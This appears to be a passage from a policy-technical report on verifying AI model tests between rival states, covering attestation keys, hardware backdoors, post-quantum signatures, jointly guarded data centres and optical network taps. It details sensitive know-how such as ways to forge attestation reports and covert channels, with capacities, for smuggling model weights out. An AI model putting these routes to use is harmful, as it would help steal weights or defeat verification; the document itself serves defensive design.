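B's checks would all succeed, and B would send the key that decrypts its questions to a computer with no protection. A list of approved chips would not help if it contained only serial numbers, because the forger could put any serial number in the certificate. Gloria Z considers the origin of the keys the hardest part of TEE hardware to accept.

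B can make this forgery harder by recording each chip's public key while both states have the chip in front of them, and later accepting only that key. A new certificate for a different key would then be useless. But the maker generated the chip's secret before fusing it into the chip, and can still sign as that chip if it kept a copy.

| What the maker could do | What it would need | What B might notice |
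|---|---|---|
| Certify a false key | One of the upper signing keys | A public key that differs from the recorded one |
| Sign with a real chip's key | A copy of the chip's secret from the factory | Nothing |
| Install hostile firmware | The firmware signing key and access to the machine | A new hash, unless the maker lists it as a normal version |
| Build a backdoor into the circuits | Control of the design or the factory | Nothing in the report |

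NVIDIA, Intel and AMD are all American companies. Suppose the United States hosts a test of its own model on their hardware, and China has to rely on the result. China would have to believe that all three companies would refuse a secret request from their government to help it cheat, or that the government would never make one. If China hosted a test of its own model on the same hardware, the United States would have better evidence, because China would have to break into the chips to cheat. If both tests used chips from Huawei, a Chinese company, China would have the better evidence.

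### What Beijing and Washington suspect

China raised such doubts officially in July 2025, when its internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over the H20, a GPU made for the Chinese market. Fortune (2025) reported that the regulator was concerned that the chips could be tracked and turned off remotely. In its statement, printed in English in Security Affairs' *China Presses Nvidia Over Alleged Backdoors in H20 Chips Amid Tech Tensions*, the regulator pointed to US lawmakers who wanted tracking in exported chips, and to unnamed American experts who had supposedly revealed that NVIDIA's technology for tracking and remote shutdown was already mature. It did not describe a backdoor that anyone had found.

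NVIDIA replied that its chips have no backdoors and give nobody remote access or control, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*. In its blog post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, NVIDIA added that its GPUs should not have such features.

The US Congress has since made the Chinese concern more reasonable. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require a way to verify the location of exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it in March 2026. An amendment submitted in June to the House Rules Committee (2026) would give the government a year to require that every covered chip sent abroad carry a mechanism that reliably shows illegal diversion.

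The bill would allow facility inspections or company declarations, but its toughest option would require the GPU itself to signal its location. The chip industry's trade association called the tracking requirements potentially infeasible. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had privately said they could do the tracking. Foster had nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not comment.

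A location signal does not expose a model's weights. But if the signal depends on NVIDIA's closed firmware, China would have to trust the company's claim that the firmware does nothing else. The law would also confirm that the US government can require a feature in chips that China buys.

American politicians distrust NVIDIA for the opposite reason. In November 2026, three committee chairmen said they wanted answers about the company's role in giving dangerous Chinese actors access to advanced chips, and about "a potential Chinese intelligence asset" (House Select Committee on China, *Jensen Huang and NVIDIA Agree to Appear Before Congress*, 2026). Huang, NVIDIA's longtime leader, and Tim Teter, its top lawyer, gave interviews on December 1 and 2. The House Select Committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, alleged that Teter had revealed a secret agreement with the Chinese Communist Party, in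 which NVIDIA promised not to move critical technology to the United States as a condition for buying the networking company Mellanox (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar*, 2026). Moolenaar also said that Huang had taken a personal laptop and phone to China. Both claims come from one politician's summaries of the interviews.

Shipping records provide firmer evidence that chips reach customers the US government wants to exclude. *Nvidia chip export loophole clouds US-China AI summit talks* (Pao, 2026) describes a New York Times investigation of Aivres, a Californian subsidiary of the blacklisted Chinese server maker Inspur. Aivres exported more than $3 billion of computers with Blackwell chips to Southeast Asia, where Chinese companies including ByteDance and Alibaba used them. NVIDIA says it does not support diversion and sells only to well-known partners.

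None of these allegations concerns signing keys. But a Chinese agent who copied one of NVIDIA's upper keys could forge reports as easily as NVIDIA could, so the United States would also want to know how the company guards those keys. The trade in Southeast Asia gives China another way to get chips for practising physical attacks.

The dispute may also limit the choice of test machine. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that congressional leaders have cleared three export-control bills for inclusion in the annual defence bill. One would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The US government still allows sales of the older H200 case by case, but that chip does not encrypt the links between GPUs. A modern test machine in China might therefore need a legal exemption.

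### Why inspection does not settle it

Factories test whether a chip does what its designers intended, but not whether it does anything else. Researchers have shown that a factory could add a tiny analogue circuit to a finished processor design, and that ordinary software could later trigger this circuit to take over the computer. Normal tests would be unlikely to trigger it.

Inspectors could look for such a circuit under an electron microscope, but they would destroy the chip, because they have to remove its layers one by one to photograph them. A B200 has 208 billion transistors on roughly 1,600 square millimetres of silicon. At 5 nanometres per pixel, an image of one layer takes about 64 trillion pixels. A microscope that recorded 20 million pixels a second would need 37 days to photograph that layer, and a chip has many layers. A state could buy more microscopes, so time alone does not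 make the inspection impossible.

The inspectors would also need to know what the chip should look like. Baker and colleagues list comparing a scanned layout with the design code as an open research problem. NVIDIA would have to provide that code, which is among its most valuable secrets, and the inspectors would have to find any backdoor already written into it.

*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys the ways of checking chips from design through manufacturing and concludes that no single technique gives enough protection. Cankaya and colleagues pick out three of the attacks in the survey, none of which a software update can repair. A supplier can hide a malicious function in a circuit block sold to the designer. A factory can change the dopants, the trace atoms that control how silicon conducts, so that a transistor misbehaves although its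 shape and wiring look normal. Somebody can also put a different piece of silicon into the package.

Because inspection destroys the chip, A and B have to inspect some chips and use others. If a backdoor is in every chip, one sample is enough, provided the inspectors recognise it. If an attacker has altered only m chips in a batch of N, and the inspectors destroy k at random, they miss all the altered ones with probability

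C(N − m, k) / C(N, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Suppose the states buy 100 GPUs, destroy 92 and put the other eight in the test machine. If one of the 100 was altered, there is still an 8 per cent chance that it is in the machine. This also assumes perfect inspectors and a draw that the attacker could not predict.

The states might not believe each other's findings either. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a post on a forum run by the blockchain research company Flashbots, points out that a half-destroyed chip may no longer be able to prove its identity with its key. B could therefore show A a damaged chip with a backdoor and falsely claim that it came from the batch. The post suggests registering every chip beforehand, mixing in some that the organisers have deliberately altered, and shuffling them with a public random number.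 The organisers would commit in advance to which chips they had altered. If the inspectors missed those chips, there would be little reason to trust their verdict on the rest.

Ilhan and colleagues recommend several layers of checks by neutral organisations, with the strictest for the most critical chips. A single test machine needs only a handful of processors, so the states could apply the strictest checks to all of them. But Gloria Z notes that giving an auditor access to the factory only means trusting the auditor instead of the maker. Flashbots is more optimistic. *ZTEE2 Supply Chains* describes a verifiable supply chain as within reach, although the company acknowledges that it requires more fundamental research.

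### Open designs for the root of trust

The root of trust is a much smaller part of the chip than the circuits that run the model. OpenTitan, which Google started, is a public design for a separate security chip used in some Chromebooks. Caliptra, developed by AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, is a public design for a block inside a larger processor. Caliptra measures the firmware at start-up and holds the keys that identify the chip.

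With such a design, engineers from both states could read the circuits that measure software and sign reports, and look for a way to make them produce false reports. Baker and colleagues want designers to go further and publish thoroughly vetted designs for confidential computing and tamper protection, and they want chip makers to build these designs into leading AI chips.

An open design does not prove that the factory built the chip to that design. B would still have to compare the silicon with the published design, though this is easier for a small block. The rest of the GPU, which handles the unencrypted weights, could also contain a backdoor. NVIDIA would still issue the certificates, so it could certify a false key even for a chip whose Caliptra block matches the published design.

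### Keys that the maker does not know

A physically unclonable function, or PUF, derives a chip's key from tiny manufacturing differences. For example, each memory cell tends to settle at 0 or 1 when the chip powers on, and the pattern differs from chip to chip. A few cells settle differently from one start to the next, so the chip uses error correction to recover the same pattern and then calculates the key from it. The maker doesn't need to choose a secret or burn one into fuses. Gloria Z sees this as the way to bind an identity to a chip without trusting whoever supplied the key.

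Someone still has to record which public key belongs to which chip. If NVIDIA does this in its factory, B has to trust NVIDIA's certificate as before. A dishonest maker could also read the pattern during production, or build a chip that ignores the pattern and uses a key the maker knows. A PUF helps most if both states watch the chip produce its public key for the first time and record the key themselves.

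Alternatively, A, B and the maker could each contribute part of the secret. The chip would hash the three parts together to get its key:

K = H(s_M ‖ s_A ‖ s_B)

where s_M, s_A and s_B are long random numbers from the maker, A and B. Anyone who lacks one of the three numbers cannot calculate K. B therefore only has to keep its own number secret, even if A and the maker work together. Caliptra's specification already allows something similar, since an owner can burn its own random numbers into the chip after delivery, and the chip derives an additional identity key from them.

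Both states would then sign the certificate for the chip's public key and ignore certificates signed by the maker alone, so the maker could not by itself certify a chip that does not exist. This procedure would cost little for one machine, but a cloud company could not realistically bring each of its millions of customers to the factory. The remaining danger is that the chip could contain a circuit that leaks K, or that an attacker could extract K through a physical attack.

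### Chips from rival makers

States A and B could run the same test on an NVIDIA machine and a Huawei machine and accept the score only if the two results match. A government that controlled only one of the makers could then not forge the result alone. Small differences in rounding could change a few answers, so the states would have to agree on how far apart the two scores may be.

Using two machines increases the risk of leaks, as does the Cambridge team's idea of auditing on several makers' TEEs. Suppose each machine has a 10 per cent chance of being compromised, independently of the other. There is then a 1 per cent chance that both are compromised, which would let someone forge matching scores, but a 19 per cent chance that at least one is, which is enough to leak the weights and questions. A might accept that risk for an old model but probably not for its best one.

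The states can reduce the risk of leaks by giving the two makers' chips different jobs. A Huawei chip could control the only connection out of an NVIDIA machine and let through only the agreed score. A backdoor in the GPU could still change the score, but it would have much more trouble sending out the weights. Cankaya and colleagues take this further with a monitoring system in which the two sides never have to trust the same processor.

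### Older chips

For the simplest tasks, the states could use chips old enough to inspect thoroughly. In *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (2019), Kütt and Glaser used the 6502, a 1975 processor with about 3,500 transistors, to build a device for checking warheads during nuclear disarmament. The chip's designers are very unlikely to have planned a backdoor for this use, because nobody had imagined it yet.

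Inspection is also far quicker. A 25-square-millimetre chip with large features might need a resolution of only 50 nanometres per pixel. At that resolution, the microscope that took 37 days to photograph one layer of a B200 would photograph a layer of this chip in about eight minutes.

Such a chip is far too slow to run an AI model, but it could hold a signing key, compare hashes or count the bits that leave the machine. A slightly newer one could also check modern signatures. Older chips can therefore do some of the root of trust's work, but the weights would still have to be on a GPU that nobody can fully inspect, and the older chips cannot make that GPU trustworthy.

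### The signatures behind the reports

Even an honest chip maker cannot protect a key that someone can calculate from public information. All three companies sign their reports with ECDSA, a signature method based on elliptic curves, according to their specifications and published verification software.

| Hardware | Signature on the report | Signatures on the certificates above it |
|---|---|---|
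| NVIDIA H100 | ECDSA, curve P-384 | ECDSA, curve P-384 |
| AMD SEV-SNP | ECDSA, curve P-384 | RSA, 4,096-bit keys |
| Intel TDX | ECDSA, curve P-256 | ECDSA, curve P-256 |

Each of these curves consists of the points that satisfy y² = x³ − 3x + b, using remainders after division by a large prime number. A rule for adding two points gives a third. The signer chooses a secret number d and publishes the point Q = dG, which is a fixed public point G added to itself d times. The best published method for finding d from Q on an ordinary computer takes about 2¹²⁸ steps on P-256 and about 2¹⁹² on P-384. Anyone who found a much faster method could work out the chip makers' secret keys from their public ones and sign false certificates.

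An old suspicion concerns the number b, which comes from a hash of a seed. For a standard adopted in 2000, the US National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds without explanation. If the agency had known of a secret class of weak curves, it could have tried seeds until one produced such a curve.

Anthropic largely removed this suspicion on October 16, 2026. *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* reports that one of the company's internal models took less than half an hour to trace the seeds to an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock. Filippo Valsorda, who had announced a bounty for the answer, reproduced the result in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026). An agency that used the numbers its generator produced would have had little opportunity to search for a weak curve. Chinese cryptographers can repeat the calculation, so they don't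 have to rely on an American company's claim.

A more worrying announcement followed on December 5, when Anthropic and OpenAI said that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, 2026). They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods, but they see no immediate threat to the public. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery is valid and concerns algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

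*FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (Bloomingbit, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that the findings do not break RSA-2048. That is mildly reassuring about AMD's upper certificates, which use longer RSA keys, but it is not evidence that ECDSA is safe. If ECDSA is affected, attackers might be able to forge all three makers' attestation reports, and a state might be able to afford an attack that is too expensive for criminals.

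States do not share this uncertainty equally. The companies told the US government first, and it briefed Britain. Unless China has the same information, it cannot tell whether the United States could forge an attestation report today. Before relying on these signatures, China would reasonably demand to know which algorithms are affected, but the companies are keeping that secret.

### Moving to post-quantum signatures

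NIST published two replacement signature standards in August 2024, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, both designed to resist quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI say the new weaknesses do not affect the US post-quantum standards, and both companies plan to complete their own switch in the first half of 2027. On December 2, the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch.

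The size of ML-DSA keys and signatures is not a serious obstacle for a test between states. At its highest security level, ML-DSA has signatures of 4,627 bytes and public keys of 2,592 bytes, compared with about 96 bytes each for ECDSA on P-384. For a chain of five certificates, the keys and signatures would grow from about 1 kilobyte to 36 kilobytes in total, which is still tiny compared with the model's weights.

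Replacing the signatures in existing chips is harder. A firmware update could in principle derive a new kind of key from the secret already in the chip, and the maker could certify that key. But the maker has to know that the new key comes from the real chip. If the chip proves this over a network with its old ECDSA key, anyone who can break ECDSA can enrol a false key instead. The makers would have to finish enrolling the new keys before an attacker can break ECDSA, or enrol each chip in person. A and B could enrol one machine in person.

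The code that checks the first firmware's signature at start-up is permanent, so an update cannot change the algorithm it uses. If an attacker can forge that signature, the chip will start malicious firmware, which could then misreport everything that follows. Chips with this weakness need replacing. The newer version of Caliptra supports ML-DSA, a post-quantum signature algorithm, so a chip built around it could use post-quantum signatures from the start.

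Having their test program sign the score with ML-DSA would not protect A and B from forged reports, because B learns the program's public key from the chip's report, and a forged report could name any key. New signatures on the reports themselves would prevent this, but NVIDIA, Intel and AMD would still have sole control over certifying them unless both states also signed the certificates.

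## Guarding the hardware jointly and checking it from outside

Most physical attacks on existing machines, including the Battering RAM attack from KU Leuven, require someone to open the server. If A and B guard the machine together, neither can open it without the other's guards noticing. Joint guarding also makes forged certificates less useful, because B's inspectors can watch the cable that leads to the real chip. Guards can't protect against a factory backdoor or an undisclosed software flaw, so the two states would still want checks that don't depend on any one chip.

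### One data centre for commitments, another for tests

Harack and colleagues divide the work between A's own data centre, where A trains and runs its models, and a joint data centre, which A and B build, inspect and guard together, preferably on neutral ground.

The hardware in A's data centre hashes the models, inputs and outputs it handles. B receives these hashes as commitments, while A keeps the data. When B wants to test a model, A sends an encrypted copy to the joint data centre, where the approved program checks it against the earlier commitment and runs the test. The machines then delete everything. Because B has inspected the hardware at both sites, it knows that the commitment came from A's working machines and that the test used the same model.

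Under this design, neither state has sole control of the machine during the most dangerous step, when A's weights and B's questions are both unencrypted on it. The joint site can also be small, since one server or rack would be enough for A and B's test. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that if trustworthy chips are scarce, states could use them only to test finished models and not to oversee whole training runs. The shared hardware would still run a TEE, because guards can't stop one program from reading another's memory.

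A prototype of the software for such a site may already exist. Tinfoil (2026) describes working with Alejandro Tlaie Boria of Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, on tests that run inside TEEs and release only agreed results. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* adds a standard interface that lets an evaluator study a model's internal signals without seeing its weights, and a controlled exit that limits how much information leaves. Cankaya and colleagues point to Tlaie Boria's work as a model for a facility where A would repeat past computations that B has challenged. The design relies on ordinary confidential computing, so rival states would need to run it inside the guarded building.

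### Building the site and keeping it closed

A and B could convert an existing building, but Harack and colleagues warn that inspecting it thoroughly might use up the time saved by not building a new one. In a new building, engineers from both states can compare the walls, wiring and equipment with the agreed plans during construction. They can label each chip cheaply by gluing glitter to it and photographing the random pattern, which is hard to copy.

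After that, everything that enters or leaves has to pass through a few gates that both states watch. The START nuclear treaty had rules for this kind of monitoring. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates such monitoring as highly feasible for AI data centres within two years, and counting the chips inside as feasible within one. The guards' job is harder than it was in the Cold War, because a transmitter can now be tiny and a small drone could carry one in.

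The building may have no data connection (an air gap). Couriers would bring A's encrypted weights on a disk and deliver the key separately. As long as the disk stays under guard, B would have to smuggle out the model itself, whereas if A sent the encrypted file over a cable, B could record it and would then need to smuggle out only a 256-bit key to have the whole model.

The sensors that watch the building have to report to someone, which is difficult across an air gap. Harack and colleagues leave this problem open, but for verdicts that human assessors reach inside, they suggest a flag that observers can see from far outside.

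The sensors should detect anyone reaching into the server cabinet without revealing anything about the calculations. Cameras, radar, microphones and accelerometers can do this if A and B place them carefully. Power meters are riskier. Harack and colleagues note that sampling a GPU's power use 1,000 times a second can reveal data even when the GPU is in confidential mode, but they consider aggregated readings safe.

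Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, separates what guards must watch all the time from what they can check at random:

| Watch continuously | Inspect at random intervals |
|---|---|
| Who enters and leaves, and which devices they touch | Optical parts that direct or copy data |
| Suspicious radio signals or sounds from the servers | Whether the sensors work as specified |
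| The cables of sensors and monitoring devices | Who made each device |
| The outer perimeter | Any anti-tamper seals |

In this scheme, B's radio and sound sensors send out nothing except an alarm.

Cankaya also describes a way to check that a machine has deleted everything. The inspectors fill all its memory with random data, then request random pieces of that data under a tight deadline. A machine that returns the right pieces on time has no room left for A's weights or B's questions, provided it can't fetch them from elsewhere. Cankaya estimates that this would take tens of minutes for the fast memory of a group of servers and hours for their solid-state drives.

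### Failed parts and sealed cases

Chips eventually break, and someone then has to open the machine. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the failure rate from Meta's record of training Llama 3, in which 16,384 GPUs had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, a test server with eight GPUs would fail about once in 260 days, while a data centre with 10,000 GPUs would have nearly five failures a day.

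Harack and colleagues want an inspector present for repairs, which is easy to arrange at the joint data centre but inconvenient at A's own. A could also fake a failure as an excuse to open a server. A and B would be wise to keep inspected spare parts inside the joint site from the start and to wait until the machine is empty before replacing anything. They would also be wise to destroy the old part in front of both teams, since it may still contain a secret key.

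A sealed case around each server would give the guards a second way to detect tampering. *Anti Tamper Radio System Level Tamper Detection for Computing Systems* (2021) describes a case with a radio transmitter and receiver inside. The radio waves bounce off everything in the case and produce a characteristic pattern at the receiver. If someone inserts a probe or moves a part, the pattern changes, and the system raises an alarm and can erase its secrets.

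A state could buy the same server and case and practise until it knew how to keep the pattern intact. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) addresses this danger by adding a panel that can change how it reflects the waves, which makes the pattern harder to imitate.

The start-up TamperSec is developing cases for AI hardware. In a recruitment notice, jonathan h writes that they prevent even nanometre-scale modifications to AI chips. Two states would want their own laboratories to attack the cases before believing this claim. Cankaya doubts that any seal will soon give full assurance against the most capable states, and therefore treats seals as an addition to guards.

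### Where to put the joint data centre

Both states can post guards at every door, but the host state still controls the territory around the site. Harack and colleagues compare the site to an embassy, which its own state protects but the host can take by force. The host can also delay equipment, refuse visas to inspectors and monitor the site's signals from outside the fence.

| Site | Who could attack most easily | What happens if the host walks out during a test |
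|---|---|---|
| A's territory | A, to read B's questions or forge a pass | A may seize B's questions, but its own weights were never abroad |
| B's territory | B, to steal A's weights or forge a fail | B may seize a machine containing A's weights |
| A third state | The host, or whichever of A and B has more influence there | The host may seize both sides' secrets or close the site |

Harack and colleagues favour the third state, under joint control, as one of the best overall options. They suggest that each side reserve the right to wipe or destroy all the memory in the building without asking the other. At a small test site, each state could have a switch that cuts the power and so clears the GPUs' memory, and a false alarm would only mean repeating the test. An attacker would have to get past the guards before anyone reached a switch.

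Little would be lost if a state walked out between tests, because the machines would be empty. More would be lost if the states also used the site for other work. Harack and colleagues consider moving some ordinary AI computing to neutral ground, partly because a state that quit the agreement would then lose those chips. They think this would make promises more credible, and suggest that states increase the share gradually and in step. They would set up several sites in different countries to stop one host from extracting concessions by threatening closure.

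A neutral third state to host the site would be hard to find. Few countries are independent of both the United States and China, and fewer still could keep either country's intelligence services away from a site that held a frontier model. The host's own guards would be the obvious people to bribe, so A and B should treat the host as another possible attacker and give it no access to the machine room.

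### What nuclear inspectors learned

Nuclear scientists have faced nearly the same problem for decades. A state that agrees to dismantle warheads has to prove that they are real, but a measurement detailed enough to prove this also reveals how they work. The usual solution is an information barrier, which *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) describes as an electronic or software layer that hides the raw measurement and shows the inspector only "pass" or "fail".

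According to *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* (2018), a warhead authentication procedure has to accept real warheads, reject fakes, and reveal nothing secret. By then, fear of leaks had kept states from using such procedures for more than fifty years. A and B need the same three things from their test, with a decoy model in place of a fake warhead.

The United States and Russia worked on information barriers with the International Atomic Energy Agency from 1996 to 2002. In 2000, American scientists at Los Alamos showed Russian visitors a system that measured a plutonium weapon component and displayed only simple lights. Russian engineers later built their own system at Sarov and demonstrated it to Americans in 2009. The measurements worked, but neither side found a generally accepted way to confirm that the other's electronics did only what they should.

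The host and the inspector both want to be the last to handle the device. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) describes two checks. In certification, the host checks that the device is safe near a warhead and neither stores nor transmits secrets. In authentication, the inspector checks that nobody has tampered with it. Certification gives the host a good opportunity to tamper. Under the New START treaty, inspectors who brought their own equipment had to send it, or copies of it, 30 days ahead. The host could partly disassemble it for eight hours while the inspectors watched, and then stored it in its own facility between uses.

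In a project that began in 2007, British and Norwegian scientists tried to satisfy both sides by jointly designing an information barrier from simple, cheap parts. With several identical units, the parties can pick one at random for the measurement and another for the inspectors to take home and dismantle, so the host can't know which unit to alter. This works better for a box of simple electronics than for a GPU, which nobody can fully inspect even after taking it apart. Cankaya concludes that three decades of such research have produced jointly trusted electronics only for extremely simple chips.

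Some physicists have therefore tried to keep the secret out of the electronics. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (Engel and Danagoulian, 2019) showed that the measurement itself can scramble the sensitive information before any computer records it. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) reports an analogue circuit that exposes only selected parts of a neutron signal but can still tell weapon-grade uranium from a depleted-uranium fake.

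An AI model has no physical signal of this kind to measure, because it exists only as data and needs a digital chip to run. But unlike a warhead, it can be identified exactly by its hash. A and B can also borrow the physicists' idea of using parts simple enough to inspect for the jobs that both must trust.

### Network taps without a shared processor

One such part is an optical splitter. In its simplest form, it is two glass fibres fused together so that light from one also passes into the other. It copies a signal without a processor, and an inspector can check it under a microscope.

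In 2026, Cankaya and colleagues presented a gateway that uses splitters. All cables between A's data centre and the outside world would pass through it. The gateway would give B a hash of all data entering or leaving, while A would keep the data itself and could later prove what it was.

1. **Clean the packets.** Data travels in packets, whose headers contain fields that a sender can fill freely and could use to hide messages. The gateway overwrites these fields with random values and sends the packets on at a fixed rhythm.
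2. **Hash the contents.** A processor that B trusts hashes the data and sends only the hashes towards B.
3. **Let A check B's processor.** A splitter gives A a copy of the outgoing signal. A calculates the hashes itself and sees whether anything else is leaving.
4. **Remove hidden signals.** A device that A trusts receives the hashes and transmits them again at regular times, in case B's processor has hidden data in the timing or the light.
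5. **Let B check A's device.** Another splitter returns the final signal to B's processor, which confirms that A has not changed the hashes.

Neither state may choose the random values in the packet headers, because it could use them to send messages. Each state therefore commits to a secret number, and then both reveal their numbers and combine them bit by bit, writing 1 where the bits differ and 0 where they agree. If A's number is 1011 and B's is 0110, the result is 1101. As long as one of the two numbers is truly random, so is the result.

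The states also have to include enough data in each hash that B can't guess the contents. If each hash covered a single token, B could hash all 200,000 or so tokens in a typical model's vocabulary and look up every token that A's model wrote. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that with one fast chip running for a month, B could guess meaningful sequences of up to about seven tokens. They recommend that each hash cover at least ten tokens, or many packets together.

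Storage is cheap. If 100,000 GPUs each produce 2,000 tokens a second, and each token is very wastefully formatted to take up 200 bytes, A would have to keep 1.26 billion gigabytes a year. That fits on 45,000 hard drives of 28 terabytes each, which would have cost about €22.5 million in early 2026, less than 1 per cent of the cost of such a data centre. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration gateway to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, with comparatively little spent on parts.

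Some hidden channels remain. The last column of the table shows how long A would need to smuggle out a one-terabyte model through each.

| Hidden channel | Estimated capacity | Time for one terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| Small deviations in the model's answers that a re-run would tolerate | 40 million bits a second from 200,000 GPUs | Under 3 days |
| The number of packets sent in each 10-millisecond interval | About 1,900 bits a second on one link | About 130 years |
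| Answers broken off at a chosen point by a faked hardware failure | About 1,000 bits a day from 200,000 GPUs | About 20 million years |

The order in which packets from different connections leave could carry far more hidden information than the number of packets, so the gateway has to impose a fixed order. It could also fix the number of packets per connection, which would remove most of the second channel. Exactly repeatable computation would close the first channel. But even 1,000 bits a day are enough to send out a decryption key or the answer to an important question. The gateway therefore makes it hard to get a secretly trained model out, but does much less to prevent someone from secretly using one inside and sending out short conclusions.

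The tap also does nothing about data that leaves by radio, through power lines or on a disk in someone's pocket, so it depends on the guards to cover those routes. Nobody has built the complete device yet. Stock exchanges and military networks already use similar taps, but their users have to trust whoever operates them.

### An audit room inside A's data centre

In the separate working paper, Cankaya applies the same principle to the tests themselves. A small guarded room inside A's data centre would contain at least three computers from different suppliers, one trusted by A, one by B and one by a third party. Splitters would send the same data to each computer. The computers would do the same work and compare results, and nothing would leave the room unless the results matched.

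A benefits because its weights never leave its own site, even in encrypted form. B can believe the result because B's own computer helped produce it, which would make it easier for B to accept A as the host. To forge a passing result, A would have to corrupt its own computer, B's and the third party's, in a room that B's guards also watch.

The arrangement protects B's questions less well, because they would be unencrypted on A's computer in A's building. A faces a corresponding risk, since B's computer would be processing A's weights. Cankaya acknowledges that a leak of even a few bits could matter here and wants much stricter shielding than for ordinary servers. Such shielding is at least practical, since there would be perhaps three racks to guard.

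The computers can be small and simple if they hand the heavy work to fast, untrusted GPUs. To check an old computation, B's computer sends the GPU the inputs but withholds the result that A declared, so a corrupted GPU has no declared result to copy. This doesn't work for a new test, which has no declared result to withhold. B then has to rely on comparing chips from different suppliers, and those chips would have to produce identical results. Cankaya cites a system called Verde that achieves this across several NVIDIA GPUs, though these all come from one maker.

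The states also need rules for handling disagreements between the computers. A cosmic ray or a software bug can make two honest computers disagree, and B could also trigger a disagreement on purpose to send an observer one bit of information. Cankaya wants the states to measure the normal error rate beforehand, agree on a limit, and investigate in fixed steps if errors exceed it. The reasoning is that A wants to cheat secretly, so random checks can deter it if the chance of discovery, multiplied by the loss A would suffer if caught, exceeds what A expects to gain.

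### Do the six layers fail separately?

Baker and colleagues place confidential computing among six "largely independent" layers of verification. They argue that a full version of any one layer could verify compliance on its own, and that several together would make up for each other's weaknesses.

| Layer | What B could learn from it | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips, including TEEs | What code and models the chips ran | Chip makers, their keys and physical security |
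| Network taps | Whether data exchanged between chips fits the declared work | Vetted devices, guarded cables and a trusted cluster for the analysis |
| Analogue sensors, such as power meters | Whether the declared work accounts for the chips' activity | Guarded sensors and a trusted cluster for the analysis |
| Whistleblowers | Violations that staff know about | Staff who know and dare to speak |
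| Interviews | Contradictions between accounts | Accomplices who lie badly |
| National intelligence | Potentially any violation, including hidden sites | Sources that A hasn't found |

The layers are only partly independent, as the right-hand column shows. All three technical layers need physical security in A's data centre, and much of their data has to go to a trusted cluster for confidential analysis. If A corrupted that cluster, it could make the taps and the sensors appear to support the same false account. The three human layers also overlap, because the employee who might talk to an inspector is often the one who might contact a whistleblower programme or a foreign spy.

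A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose each technical layer alone misses a violation 30 per cent of the time. If the three are independent, all of them miss it with probability 0.3³, or 2.7 per cent. Now suppose there is also a 10 per cent chance that A has corrupted something they all depend on. The chance of a miss rises to

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3³ ≈ 12.4 per cent

A fourth technical layer with the same weak point would reduce this only to 10.7 per cent. A human source who is just as unreliable but doesn't depend on the shared equipment would reduce it to 3.7 per cent. These numbers are invented, but with any similar ones B would gain more from a mediocre check of a different kind than from another good device in the same building.

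Extra devices also increase the risk of leaks, just as a test machine from a second maker would. For the test itself, B has fewer layers than the table suggests, because power meters and whistleblowers can't show whether a model scored 120 or 620.

### How long it would take and what it would cost

Harack and colleagues think that monitoring hardware outside the AI chips could be ready after as little as several months of focused work, while new security features inside the chips would take at least a few years. They believe that construction of a joint data centre could start immediately, but they can't point to a publicly known way to secure it against the most capable states. The SL5 task force has a target of 2028 or 2029, but that target is for companies that don't have a rival's inspectors inside their facilities.

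Cankaya considers it politically necessary to keep the cost of a system that monitors all of A's data centres below 10 per cent of the hardware's cost, and desirable to keep it below 1 per cent. No one has built enough of the system to test whether it can meet these targets.

A single test site would cost little by comparison. Keeping one guard post staffed at all times takes about five people, allowing for shifts and holidays. Three posts with guards from both states at each would therefore need 30 people, who would cost $4.5 million a year at $150,000 each. The states would also have to pay for inspectors, the building and the machines, but even several times the guards' cost would be small next to the cost of training a frontier model. A and B could therefore afford to open a site soon and use it for older models first, while their own specialists try to break into it.
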